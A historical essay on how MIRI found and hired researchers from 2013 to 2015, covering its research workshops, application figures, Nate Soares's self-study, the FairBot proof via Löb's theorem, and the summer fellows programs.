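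According to Yudkowsky, Christiano arrived with the idea, and the group spent the week proving that version after version would not work. A version that might work appeared a day after the workshop was supposed to end. A commenter remembered this happening on the last day, when only Christiano and Herreshoff still had the energy to come into the office.

The week's success persuaded MIRI to hold more workshops. It was weak evidence that the method worked, since there had been only one such week and Christiano had brought the central idea with him. The week was more informative about the guests, because Yudkowsky had watched them work on a hard problem throughout.

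### The five workshops of 2013

Through its 2013 workshops, MIRI wanted to make progress on its research problems, introduce more researchers to them, and find out whom to hire to work on them full time. The dates and numbers below come from MIRI's *Research Workshops* and its review of the year.

| Dates in 2013 | Place | People | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April | Berkeley | 12 | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three problems, including a paper on cooperation between programs |
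| 8–14 July | Berkeley | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty | A proof about the limits of learning mathematics from examples |
| 7–13 September | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | New toy problems and some progress on earlier ideas |
| 23–29 November | Oxford | 11 | Self-reflective agents, logical uncertainty | Ideas that the December group developed |
| 14–20 December | Berkeley | 13 | The same as in November | Seven technical reports |

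The April workshop was the broadest because MIRI wanted to learn quickly which problems it could make progress on and which researchers were most likely to contribute later, so it brought together as many problems and researchers as it could. It planned to have 12 people for nine days and then only the original four for the rest of the three weeks (MIRI, 2013), but five stayed throughout. Christiano's probability scheme was one of the three projects that progressed most. Another was a theorem about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, which Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc, had begun in LessWrong posts and discussed with Yudkowsky while visiting for a CFAR workshop in 2012. The third was an approach to the Löbian obstacle by Benja Fallenstein, a graduate student at the University of Bristol.

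Yudkowsky had also brought a draft on "tiling agents", programs that build successors that build their own successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles. He revised it heavily after the workshop and published it in June.

The July workshop was smaller and lasted a week, and MIRI judged that it produced less progress per day than April's. MIRI had announced the Löbian obstacle as its focus, but the chief result was about logical uncertainty. Some mathematical statements have the form "every number passes a certain test", such as "every even number above two is the sum of two primes". Others have the form "for every number there is a further number of a certain kind", such as "there is always a larger pair of primes two apart". The participants proved that a reasoner designed to become certain of all true statements of the first form, by learning from examples, can give true statements of the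 second form a probability that shrinks to zero.

The September workshop brought in people from the older decision theory discussions, including Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich. They listed problems that seemed clear enough to state, extended LaVictoire's work and made some progress on a formal version of Dai's decision theory. In November the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, hosted the only workshop outside Berkeley. Its guests included Bas Steunebrink, who had written about self-improving programs with Jürgen Schmidhuber.

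### December and the procrastination paradox

Results from the earlier workshops had been slow to appear, even as drafts, so the participants in December wrote theirs up during the workshop and in the days just after it, according to Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* (2013). The seven reports are short and rough, but they show who did what more clearly than a polished paper with many authors would.

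Yudkowsky wrote up the "procrastination paradox", a problem with a proposed way round the Löbian obstacle. Herreshoff had shown that there can be an infinite sequence of consistent logical systems in which each system trusts whatever the next one proves. In the paradox, a sequence of agents uses these systems, and each agent wants somebody to press a button eventually. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it later. It trusts its successor's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and leaves it alone. The second agent reasons the same way about the third, and so on for ever, so nobody presses the button. Every agent has proved the false statement that the button will get pressed, although none of the systems contradicts itself.

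Fallenstein found that a weaker kind of trust avoids this. If each system proves only that the next one is consistent, the whole sequence can be free of false theorems. Each system can still accept the next one's proofs of a restricted class of statements, which say that every number passes a test a computer can carry out. A goal such as "the world is not destroyed before a given time" fits that class if a computer could in principle simulate the world. Fallenstein and others then combined this with the approach from April to cover further goals, and Nate Soares, the software engineer from Google, wrote up the hybrid under the name "Fallenstein's monster".

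### A week of work as a job trial

Muehlhauser's June 2012 plan ended with a three-month trial for each candidate. A workshop took only a week, which a graduate student or a Google engineer could spare without leaving their studies or job. The first day or two went to tutorials on the problems, which left newcomers perhaps five days to work on them.

During the workshops, staff could see qualities that do not appear on a CV. One question in December was whether a certain kind of circular definition picks out a single sequence of logical systems or several. Fallenstein would have guessed several. Will Sawin, from Princeton, correctly guessed that there was only one, and Nisan Stiennon of Stanford wrote up the proof. An employer who watched this would learn something about Sawin's judgement, Stiennon's readiness to work carefully on a result that began as someone else's hunch, and Fallenstein's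 ability to admit publicly to being wrong.

Conversation of this kind also tests skill at finding definitions, which contests don't measure. Participants had to decide what would count as a good answer before they could search for one, and had to drop attractive ideas when somebody showed that they failed. Yudkowsky cared a great deal about this willingness to drop ideas. He complained that people who invented theories of Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their theories could fail, whereas people in computer security routinely do.

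A week is too short to show whether somebody can stay with a problem for a year, or work well without Christiano in the room. Speed also made the output hard to judge. Jeremy Hahn of Harvard reported a fault in Abram Demski's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which had been the best one. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers up to some enormous limit have a certain property. It should then give a 90% probability that an arbitrary number in that range has the property, but the group concluded that Demski's method would give about 50%. Demski was not convinced. Another reader argued that the write-up conditioned on the evidence inconsistently, and was told that this was believable because the writing had been rushed. After the exchange, a modified form of the objection still stood. This was a healthy way to do research, but anyone using the report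 to decide whether to hire Hahn would have needed to wait for the comments to see which parts held up.

### The application figures

MIRI opened a workshop application form in June 2013 and had received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. The count excludes spam and applicants who plainly could not do mathematical research, such as one who wrote, "Hello, I would love to come to America to learn algebra."

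When MIRI published the figures, it had processed 180 of the 227 applicants. It had judged 60 applicants promising, or one in three if all of them came from those 180. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop in 2013. MIRI gave no breakdown of the other 37, who may have been busy or waiting for a later date.

MIRI had had little or no contact with about half of the 23 successful applicants and already knew the rest to some extent. The form therefore brought in 11 or 12 new researchers in about half a year, roughly one for every 20 applications. That was a respectable number for an institute with five employees.

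These numbers don't give MIRI's acceptance rate, because some workshop participants didn't come through the application form. Of the 35 researchers who took part in the year's workshops, including Yudkowsky, only 23 were among the promising applicants, and the other 12 came some other way. The whole April group had attended before the form existed, and it included Fallenstein, one of the two researchers MIRI hired in early 2014. Dividing those two hires by the 227 applicants gives a rate below 1%, but an accurate rate would need a count of everyone MIRI considered inviting, including people it ruled out after reading their LessWrong posts, and nobody kept one.

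The 35 people filled 55 places. Going by the attendance lists, 21 came to one workshop and 14 came to two or more during the year. Yudkowsky was at all five, Fallenstein at four and Christiano at three. Another seven people came only for the first day of a workshop, including Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and logician in Munich.

MIRI also asked first-time participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy they were that they had come. The median answer was 8.5, but people tend to give high ratings just after spending a week as guests, solving puzzles with clever people. The number of return visits is better evidence that the workshops were worth attending, though MIRI had some say in who returned.

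### Who the 35 were

Fifteen of the 35 people had a PhD. Nine of the doctorates were in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three of the 35 people were women, and three held university posts as assistant professors or above. Nearly all of the 35 were under 30 and had few publications, and most were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers.

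Twenty of the participants had no doctorate, though some were working toward one. Andrew Critch had only just finished his doctorate in mathematics when MIRI announced the July workshop. Five of the 35 worked at Google, which Yudkowsky had earlier said was not nearly high-end enough to recruit from.

The group was strong in mathematical ability by most standards but weaker in experience, and Muehlhauser concluded at the end of the year that MIRI needed to attract more experienced participants. He thought they would know more of the existing results and formal tools, have a better sense of which research tactics work, and be better at writing papers for peer review.

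In June 2012 he had argued for recruiting young people. The two positions are compatible if a team needs both young and experienced people, but his emphasis had changed after a year of watching young people work. Earlier academic work related to MIRI's problems was spread across half a dozen fields, and a 25-year-old who does not know it may spend a week rediscovering part of it. Experience would have helped less with problems that nobody had stated yet.

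Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI made about as much public progress on Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. In those 13 years, MIRI had produced some philosophical writing on decision theory, a few non-technical works and three somewhat technical papers. He added that Yudkowsky alone had done far more unpublished research in those years than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. Still, MIRI now had some of the results and colleagues that the 2012 contest winners had asked to see.

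The workshops did less to start a field. Muehlhauser had hoped that participants would keep working on the problems independently after they went home, but fewer did than he expected. A week on the Löbian obstacle is an interesting break for someone writing a thesis or looking for a postdoc, but they need their other work to get a job.

### Two hires in March 2014

In March 2014 MIRI announced that it had hired two theorists, Fallenstein after four workshops and Soares after one. With Yudkowsky, it now had three full-time researchers working on the theory. In the same notice, MIRI announced two part-time recruits who were not theorists, Katja Grace and Robby Bensinger. Bensinger wrote explanations of open problems.

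Fallenstein was the safe choice because MIRI had seen her work in April, July, November and December, and credited her with contributions to several new results. Three of the seven December reports were hers. By October, Yudkowsky had noticed that she had been spending many weeks on the subject, and said he would not be surprised if that experience were producing the skill he had found so rare.

Soares was a riskier hire. He had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses before the December workshop, where, according to the announcement, he showed that he could contribute in various ways, including writing. MIRI had complained that its researchers spent months writing up their results, with the tiling agents paper alone taking about two months of their time. Someone who could both follow the mathematics and explain it was therefore more useful to MIRI than an equally good mathematician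 who could not explain it.

LessWrong had drawn both Fallenstein and Soares to these problems before the workshops. Fallenstein had taken part in the site's discussions of decision theory, and MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) cites one of her comments in its history of the subject. Soares posted there as "So8res". The workshops let MIRI decide whether to hire them.

Counting only immediate hires also understates what the workshops achieved, since LaVictoire, who attended in April and September 2013, was on MIRI's staff by May 2015. MIRI invited only past participants to the next meeting after the announcement, held from 3 to 11 May 2014, to work on decision theory and tiling agents. All nine attendees had already been tested at a workshop, so the meeting was useful for research but could not bring in anyone new.

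### Were mathematicians the right people to test?

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics from the effective altruism movement to discuss MIRI's strategy. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had attended the April workshop; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoc in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

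According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), one of Muehlhauser's reasons for MIRI's turn to technical work was that it attracted "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy research did ("g" is psychologists' symbol for general intelligence). He wanted the smartest people in the world working on the technical problems, and hoped they would then think about strategy too. He was already getting some workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

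Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified. He said that people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the task. Everyone in the room agreed that the problem needed more people. Karnofsky later said he would prefer MIRI to recruit academics in Steinhardt's field, who worked on AI itself, rather than mathematicians. He thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained personally, and that it needed a large, decentralised field of brilliant academics, as string theory has.

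MIRI never really answered the point about skills. When Steinhardt raised "mathematicians vs. others" again towards the end, Muehlhauser called it an interesting question of tactics that he would love to discuss, then moved on to whether the research could safely be done in public. He did object to the idea that MIRI was ignoring academia. He saw engaging academics as a large part of his job, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT.

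Yudkowsky came closest to replying when he explained how he chose problems. He told the group that the Löbian obstacle was not a big obstacle to AI and that the eventual theory might avoid it, but that it was extremely valuable to MIRI because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on. In the summary that all five approved, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, he said MIRI had to get a problem half or even 80% solved before it could hand it to outsiders.

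Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed, arguing that academics learn to formalise problems themselves and need only a clear description in English. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "treasure such miracles" but would not rely on them. He admitted that their approach might work, but he expected it to fail and said that testing it would take time. Steinhardt conceded that MIRI would attract more academics with its own approach, since it would be offering them an easy paper.

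This strengthens Steinhardt's objection. MIRI picked problems that a logician could start on within a day, invited mostly mathematicians to work on them, and found that some mathematicians did well. That was a sound way to find people for those problems, but it could not show whether mathematicians were the best people for making AI safe, because the workshops tested people on little else. Steinhardt would have preferred to work on how an AI could acquire goals that its designers cannot write down. He said he could not state that problem formally, though he could probably explain why it mattered. By Yudkowsky's standard it was not ready for a workshop, so the people best suited to it would have had little chance to prove themselves at one.

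They also disagreed about what AI would look like. Steinhardt thought logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under conditions like those in which the system had been tested, and he expected a superintelligent system to face very different ones. If he was right, a talent for proof was one of the main things the job required, and MIRI's preference for recruits who had it followed from its view of the problem.

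Steinhardt also advised MIRI to ignore whether newcomers' specific proposals were reasonable for at least their first 100 hours on the subject, and to look for much more general skills instead. At 40 hours a week, one workshop covers less than half of that. He also suspected Yudkowsky of rating people by how far they agreed with things that seemed obvious to him. Yudkowsky said he could see why it looked that way from the outside, but that it did not from the inside. MIRI's stated reasons for hiring Soares fit Steinhardt's advice fairly well, since MIRI credited him with contributing in several ways and writing clearly, and did not mention any theorem of his.

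When Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, Steinhardt also suggested that differences in culture and communication style might be a bigger obstacle to engaging other researchers with MIRI's work than the number of steps in the argument (MIRI, 2014). He would have started from badly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones, and asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had already written a draft along those lines, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited by that framing.

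## What a recruit had to learn: One engineer's self-study and one workshop theorem

A workshop could only test people who already knew enough logic to follow it. In January 2013 Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, posted a syllabus on LessWrong for those who didn't, and by March MIRI had a list of recommended courses on its website. In *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser presented the list as what a researcher should study to work on MIRI's technical problems. It suggested textbooks, online courses and particular classes at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

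### The course list

The January version, Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), lists 22 subjects, each with a Berkeley course number. The numbers show each course's level, since Berkeley numbers its advanced undergraduate courses from 100 and its graduate courses from 200.

| Level at Berkeley | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Early undergraduate | Functional programming, discrete mathematics |
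| Advanced undergraduate | Cognitive science, heuristics and biases, linear algebra, set theory, mathematical logic, algorithms, numerical analysis, computability and complexity, quantum computing, combinatorics and discrete probability, machine learning, artificial intelligence, incompleteness and undecidability |
| Graduate | Parallel computing, program verification, Bayesian inference, probability theory, metamathematics, model theory, category theory |

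This is roughly a computer science degree with an unusual amount of logic. It has no course in real analysis, abstract algebra or topology, which take up much of an ordinary mathematics degree. A programmer who liked logic might therefore have had less to catch up on than a mathematics graduate who specialised in geometry.

Helm gave a reason for each subject. He recommended functional programming because machines can more easily check programs written in that style, and incompleteness because an AI that improves itself would have to work around Gödel's theorems about what a formal system can prove. One commenter complained that the list had no course in game theory, although an AI will have to deal with other agents.

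MIRI did not ask for a degree in these subjects. Helm invited anyone who had covered most of them to write to him or Malo Bourgon, and said MIRI rarely heard from such people. He pointed "strongly motivated" self-learners to the textbooks and their exercises. Below the courses he added HPMOR and the Sequences, so he also meant the syllabus to motivate readers.

The list omitted formal epistemology, the field that studies how to turn philosophical problems into mathematics, because Helm and his colleague could not find a standard class or textbook in it that they would strongly recommend. A clarification under the post explained that MIRI wanted "great mathematicians" and not great programmers, even though most of its problems were still philosophy and somebody had to turn them into mathematics first. MIRI found this skill the scarcest, but a recruit could learn every tool on the list without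 practicing it.

In November 2014 MIRI replaced Helm's list with a guide by Nate Soares, who had studied from the list the year before. The new guide was more focused and suggested an order for reading MIRI's own papers. A reader of *MIRI research guide* noticed that it had dropped algorithms, numerical analysis, functional programming, quantum and parallel computing, and machine learning. The reply attributed the change mostly to the guides' different aims. But someone who expected advanced AI to be statistical, as Steinhardt did, would be unlikely to have dropped machine learning.

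### Soares's 500 hours

Soares is the best-documented case of a recruit qualifying through self-study, because he blogged about it as he went. When he started studying, he was a software engineer at Google in Seattle with bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics.

Soares was also committed to reducing AI risk before he opened a logic textbook, and Muehlhauser had thought that commitment the hardest requirement to find. In *On saving the world* (2014), Soares recalls deciding at 14 to save the world and then spending years designing better systems of government. While building a website to teach clearer thinking, he kept finding LessWrong articles that made his points better than he could. He eventually read the Sequences properly and concluded that AI was a more pressing problem than his own. Aware that Yudkowsky's writing had biased him, he spent many months reconsidering, and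 by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) reports that he studied for slightly less than 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December 2013. Most weeks he studied for 30 to 40 hours, in the early morning, at lunch, in the evening and on long weekend days. In November he studied for only 5 to 15 hours a week because he was also taking part in a novel-writing contest. He read seven textbooks, five of them to the end. Their subjects included set theory, category theory, model theory, computability and provability logic. He later thought two of the seven were not particularly relevant to MIRI's research.

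He studied in an ordinary way, reading, doing the exercises, and writing out the hard parts in his own words. When he got stuck on a problem, he put it aside, and if that didn't help, he asked about it on a mathematics question site. He posted reviews of the books after finishing them, and wrote summaries of two MIRI papers, one on Christiano's probability scheme and one on tiling agents.

MIRI invited him to the first two days of the December workshop and told him he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed and helped Fallenstein find the hybrid approach, named after her, to the Löbian obstacle. In January 2014 he became a research associate while keeping his job at Google, and on 1 April he joined MIRI full time.

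American universities commonly count three hours of work a week for each unit of credit, so a four-unit course takes about 180 hours over a 15-week semester. By that measure, Soares's 500 hours of study amounted to a little under three courses. That is far fewer than Helm's 22 subjects, and it was enough only because Soares already knew much of the rest. His degree had covered algorithms, discrete mathematics and the foundations of computing. He had taught himself Haskell, a functional programming language, in 2008, and had dabbled in type theory and category theory. This background remained useful at MIRI. According to MIRI's *New Report*, an early publication by Soares and Fallenstein was a Haskell file containing a toy world for studying programs that modify themselves.

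His record in mathematics was thinner. He had been two years ahead of his class and had won some regional contests, but he went to school in a small rural district and, in his words, "nothing much came of it". At university he took two courses outside the computer science department, multivariable calculus and real analysis. He found the Sequences while looking for something else on the web. His case is the best single argument for MIRI's way of recruiting, because a search through lists of olympiad medallists or through mathematics departments would have missed him.

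Soares is still only one case, and a selected one. He warned his readers that what worked for him might not work for them. Several commenters were trying something similar, but nobody counted the people who bought the same books and gave up early. He also had advantages unrelated to talent. He had been exceeding expectations at Google and could let his work slip from "exemplary" to "good" without trouble, and he lived with two close friends who knew what he was doing. Even so, he lost some weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

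He also mentions in passing that he had successfully signalled his competence and drive to the right people. I suspect this mattered a good deal, because MIRI might never have invited an equally able logician who studied for the same 500 hours in private.

Soares's work after the workshop is better evidence of his ability than the workshop itself. About a year later, he reported that he had written twelve papers, nine as the main author, and had compiled MIRI's technical agenda. The number of papers does not measure their quality, but it shows that he could keep working on these problems for much longer than a week.

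### Programs that read each other

One of the seven textbooks was *The Logic of Provability* by the philosopher George Boolos. Soares read the first half. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the paper that came out of the April 2013 workshop, cites the same book as a reference for the logic it uses. The paper's first theorem is short enough to give in full and is a fair sample of what a recruit had to follow.

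In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or betrays the other ("defects"). Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets 0. In the version that Bárász and his co-authors study, the players are computer programs that play only once, and each reads the other's source code before it moves.

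By the 1980s, game theorists had a partial solution, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program, which the paper calls CliqueBot, get 2 points each, and no opponent can exploit them. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, makes both defect. Two firms' programs would also defect against each other if the firms wrote the same strategy in different programming languages.

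It would be more sensible to respond to what the opponent does than to how its code is written. A program could find out what the opponent does by running the opponent's code, but if both programs try this, each simulates the other endlessly and neither reaches a decision.

FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defecting. If its proofs are reliable, FairBot is never exploited, because it cooperates only with opponents that also cooperate. The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet. Each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

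### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

The answer depends on what "prove" means exactly. FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A statement φ is provable in PA if some proof ends with φ, and logicians write this as PA ⊢ φ.

Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. The claim "some number encodes a proof of φ" is therefore a statement of arithmetic too, written □φ. This lets PA prove things about its own proofs. Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns such statements:

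If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The part in brackets means "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Löb showed that PA proves this only for statements it can prove anyway, although anyone who trusts PA would expect it to do so for every φ, including false ones, since a false statement should have no proof. If φ is 0 = 1, the part in brackets amounts to "PA is consistent", so Löb's result implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

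The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ, which amounts to "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true". Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA also proves that ψ has a proof, and combining this with ψ gives φ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if ψ has a proof, φ has one too. The theorem assumes that PA also proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Together these give "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true", which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA therefore proves that ψ has a proof, and φ follows.

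Given the theorem, the proof for two FairBots takes five steps. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the way the programs work, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
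4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the bracket in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ. Therefore PA ⊢ (A and B).

Both FairBots cooperate, and since a proof exists, each will find it if it searches for long enough. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. They can use different programming languages and, within limits, even different formal systems.

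The result does depend on FairBot searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule seems friendlier. The proof is the same five steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

Löb's theorem is also the source of the Löbian obstacle, so anyone who had studied the obstacle, as Soares had, already knew the one theorem that FairBot needs.

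### How far 500 hours could reach

In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians new to the subject, Levine (2026) calls the FairBot proof "a simple application of Löb's theorem" and also finds the result deeply surprising. Both reactions make sense. The theorem dated from 1955 and the game from the 1980s, but asking what would happen if the players acted on proofs about each other was new. The proof used standard provability logic, and a fast learner with a background in computing could pick up enough of it in a few months to follow the proof and probably to find similar ones.

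Bárász and his co-authors credit the FairBot result to Vladimir Slepnev, the Google engineer in Zurich, who proved it in an unpublished draft, so FairBot was not really a product of the workshop. The workshop's best-known contribution was PrudentBot, which Christiano devised near the end of the April meeting. PrudentBot is a little harder than FairBot.

PrudentBot corrects a weakness in FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets 2 points when it could safely get 3. To defend exploiting such opponents, the paper gives the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and infecting friends, because the virus would behave the same way whatever the person did.

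PrudentBot therefore applies a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and exploits a program that always cooperates.

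The full paper took far longer than its first theorem suggests. According to MIRI's history of the result, Patrick LaVictoire thought he had a working program in April 2012, but in August Slepnev found that it was "fatally flawed" because of Löb's theorem. LaVictoire fixed it in September by having the program move between formal systems. In September 2013 Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, found that one claim was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. The attempted fix became so long that LaVictoire left the proof out. In December Fallenstein found another gap, in the argument that the programs' choices depend only on their logical description, and supplied patches. The paper went online in January 2014, 21 months after LaVictoire's first attempt.

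A newcomer who had read half a textbook would probably have missed these problems. Finding them didn't take a doctorate in at least two of the three cases, since Slepnev was an engineer and Fallenstein a graduate student. Both had spent a long time on this particular subject. Such familiarity takes years, and Soares gained his by joining people who already had it.

Some questions related to FairBot are much harder. A real program cannot search for proofs forever, so it needs a limit on their length. Critch proved that two FairBots with a large enough limit still cooperate. Nobody has worked out in general how large the limit must be, and Levine lists the question as an open problem. It is also unclear what would make one of these programs the best possible. For any program there is an opponent that punishes exactly that program, and Bárász and his co-authors could not find a useful definition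 of optimality that avoids such difficulties.

Soares's case suggests that 500 hours of self-study may be enough to contribute when someone has already made a problem precise and the answer needs a few chapters of an established theory. It gives little idea how long a self-taught recruit would need in logical uncertainty, which had no established theory to study.

### Had it become harder by 2019?

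In October 2019 a LessWrong user imagined a Soares six years younger who discovered the site that year, and asked whether MIRI would still hire him as a mathematician and how long it would take. As far as the user could tell, MIRI had hired no mathematicians since mid-2017. The user counted seven mathematicians and six engineers on MIRI's team page, but wasn't sure who belonged in which group because much of the recent work was secret.

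The user thought the cause was probably on MIRI's side. AI safety had grown a great deal since 2013, so there should have been more candidates, and MIRI had more money. But MIRI no longer held the kind of workshop that had let Soares prove himself, perhaps because its larger staff could now discuss ideas with one another. It may also have filled its basic research positions and become choosier. In 2013 a recruit only had to agree that AI was dangerous, since MIRI more or less was the field. By 2019 a recruit also had to prefer MIRI's approach to its rivals', and might just as easily have gone to OpenAI.

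A programmer with Soares's background might also have ended up in a different job. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) appealed for software engineers and announced that MIRI would by default keep new research private. Soares had got noticed by reading MIRI's latest papers and summarising them in public, which a newcomer could no longer do with unpublished work.

According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, MIRI's theorists had also shifted from agents that prove things about each other to agents that make probabilistic predictions. In the new framework, Löb's theorem was no longer an obstacle to an agent trusting itself, but the neat argument that makes two FairBots cooperate stopped working. A recruit who had learned what Soares learned in 2013 would have needed much more probability theory.

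MIRI's two years without a new mathematician could mean that it had raised its standard or that it had no vacancies. The replies did not settle which. One person hoped that someone from MIRI would respond. Another suspected that plenty of people could produce relevant work occasionally, but very few could do it often enough to justify a full-time post. If so, a good week at a workshop had always been a doubtful basis for hiring.

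Failure could also set back a recruit's career. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a later post, argues that people who try and fail to enter safety work based on machine learning can take at least some of their skills to a well-paid job in industry, while knowledge of agent foundations is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. Soares had avoided most of this risk by studying in the evenings and keeping his job until MIRI hired him.

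The most informative reply came from a reader who had found LessWrong in 2018 and Soares's story soon afterwards. The reader's background was similar to Soares's, except for the course in real analysis. The reader had concluded that MIRI was "full" and that more mathematicians would not help it for a while, and had therefore decided to get a degree in mathematics.

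## 2015 to 2017: Summer fellows programs and a larger research team

Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in May 2015, little more than a year after joining as a researcher. It was a good moment to recruit, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and in January the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, had brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss safety. But a workshop gave MIRI only about a week to get to know each guest, so it paid for a longer program that summer.

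### The first program

CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program over three weeks in July 2015. The idea came so late that the organisers considered waiting a year, but they decided to go ahead if they could find at least 14 good participants. A LessWrong reader suspected that the better candidates would already have summer plans. The organisers replied that they were happy with the number and quality of applications.

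They also said they could not have planned such a program a year earlier. Many mathematically able people who would have been hard to interest in AI risk in 2014 were now applying. CFAR wanted to appeal to a wide audience, and a program for MIRI now fitted its public image better.

Candidates signed up for an interview through a two-minute form. Attendance was free, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel costs. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites, because they planned to have participants teach one another and to split them up by background where necessary. Someone with a computing degree and a few months of logic, as Soares had in 2013, could apply without first impressing anyone at MIRI.

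The program aimed to improve participants as much as possible in four skills. The 2018 edition had the same aim, and *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018) lists the skills it covered. The first three were CFAR's own reasoning techniques, clear thinking about "philosophically tricky problems" as taught in the Sequences, and forecasting how AI would develop and what attempts to make it safe might achieve. Only the fourth was technical research, with crash courses in self-reference, logical uncertainty and decision theory. Muehlhauser's 2012 plan had called for training able mathematicians in AI risk and rationality, and the program provided that training.

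The 2015 program gave MIRI one full-time and two part-time researchers, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The full-time recruit was Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who was studying logic at Berkeley, also attended and became a research associate. He had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. CFAR's alumni case studies (2017) report that the program persuaded him he did not have to wait for permission.

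### Five job offers in 2015

MIRI had tied its growth plans to how much money it raised that summer. According to MIRI (2015), 258 donors gave $629,123, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then. MIRI hired four full-time research fellows during the year and offered a post to a fifth person, Mihály Bárász. Soares had moved out of research, so the four hires brought the team from three people to six.

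| Theorist | Started | Early contact | Closer to the job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | LessWrong posts and a CFAR workshop in 2012 | Research workshops and a joint paper |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Bay Area rationalist community | Spare-time research with MIRI, CFAR workshop in January 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Co-founded CFAR in 2012 | Years of work alongside MIRI's staff |
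| Mihály Bárász | Deferred | HPMOR and the Sequences | Research workshops from 2012 onwards |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Work on MIRI's problems as a graduate student | Summer Fellows Program |

LaVictoire went to the 2012 CFAR workshop while trying to choose between an academic career and data science. The workshop helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley and strengthened his ties to people around MIRI, who drew him into the research workshops. He later guessed that CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but did not expect to be well calibrated on such a question.

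Taylor had just finished a master's degree at Stanford, where she studied machine learning, and her default plan was to do research at Google. She spent much of her CFAR workshop thinking and talking about her career, and left having decided on MIRI. She thought she would probably have joined MIRI later anyway, and put the chance that she never would have at 10% to 50%. By these two guesses, CFAR's workshops account for about one of the two hires at most.

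Critch was already an insider. He writes in his online biography that he took leave from a mathematics postdoc in Ohio in September 2013 to build up CFAR. He then worked as a trader in New York before joining MIRI. MIRI (2015) praised his mathematics and his knack for explaining complex ideas, and expected his enthusiasm to help win over AI researchers.

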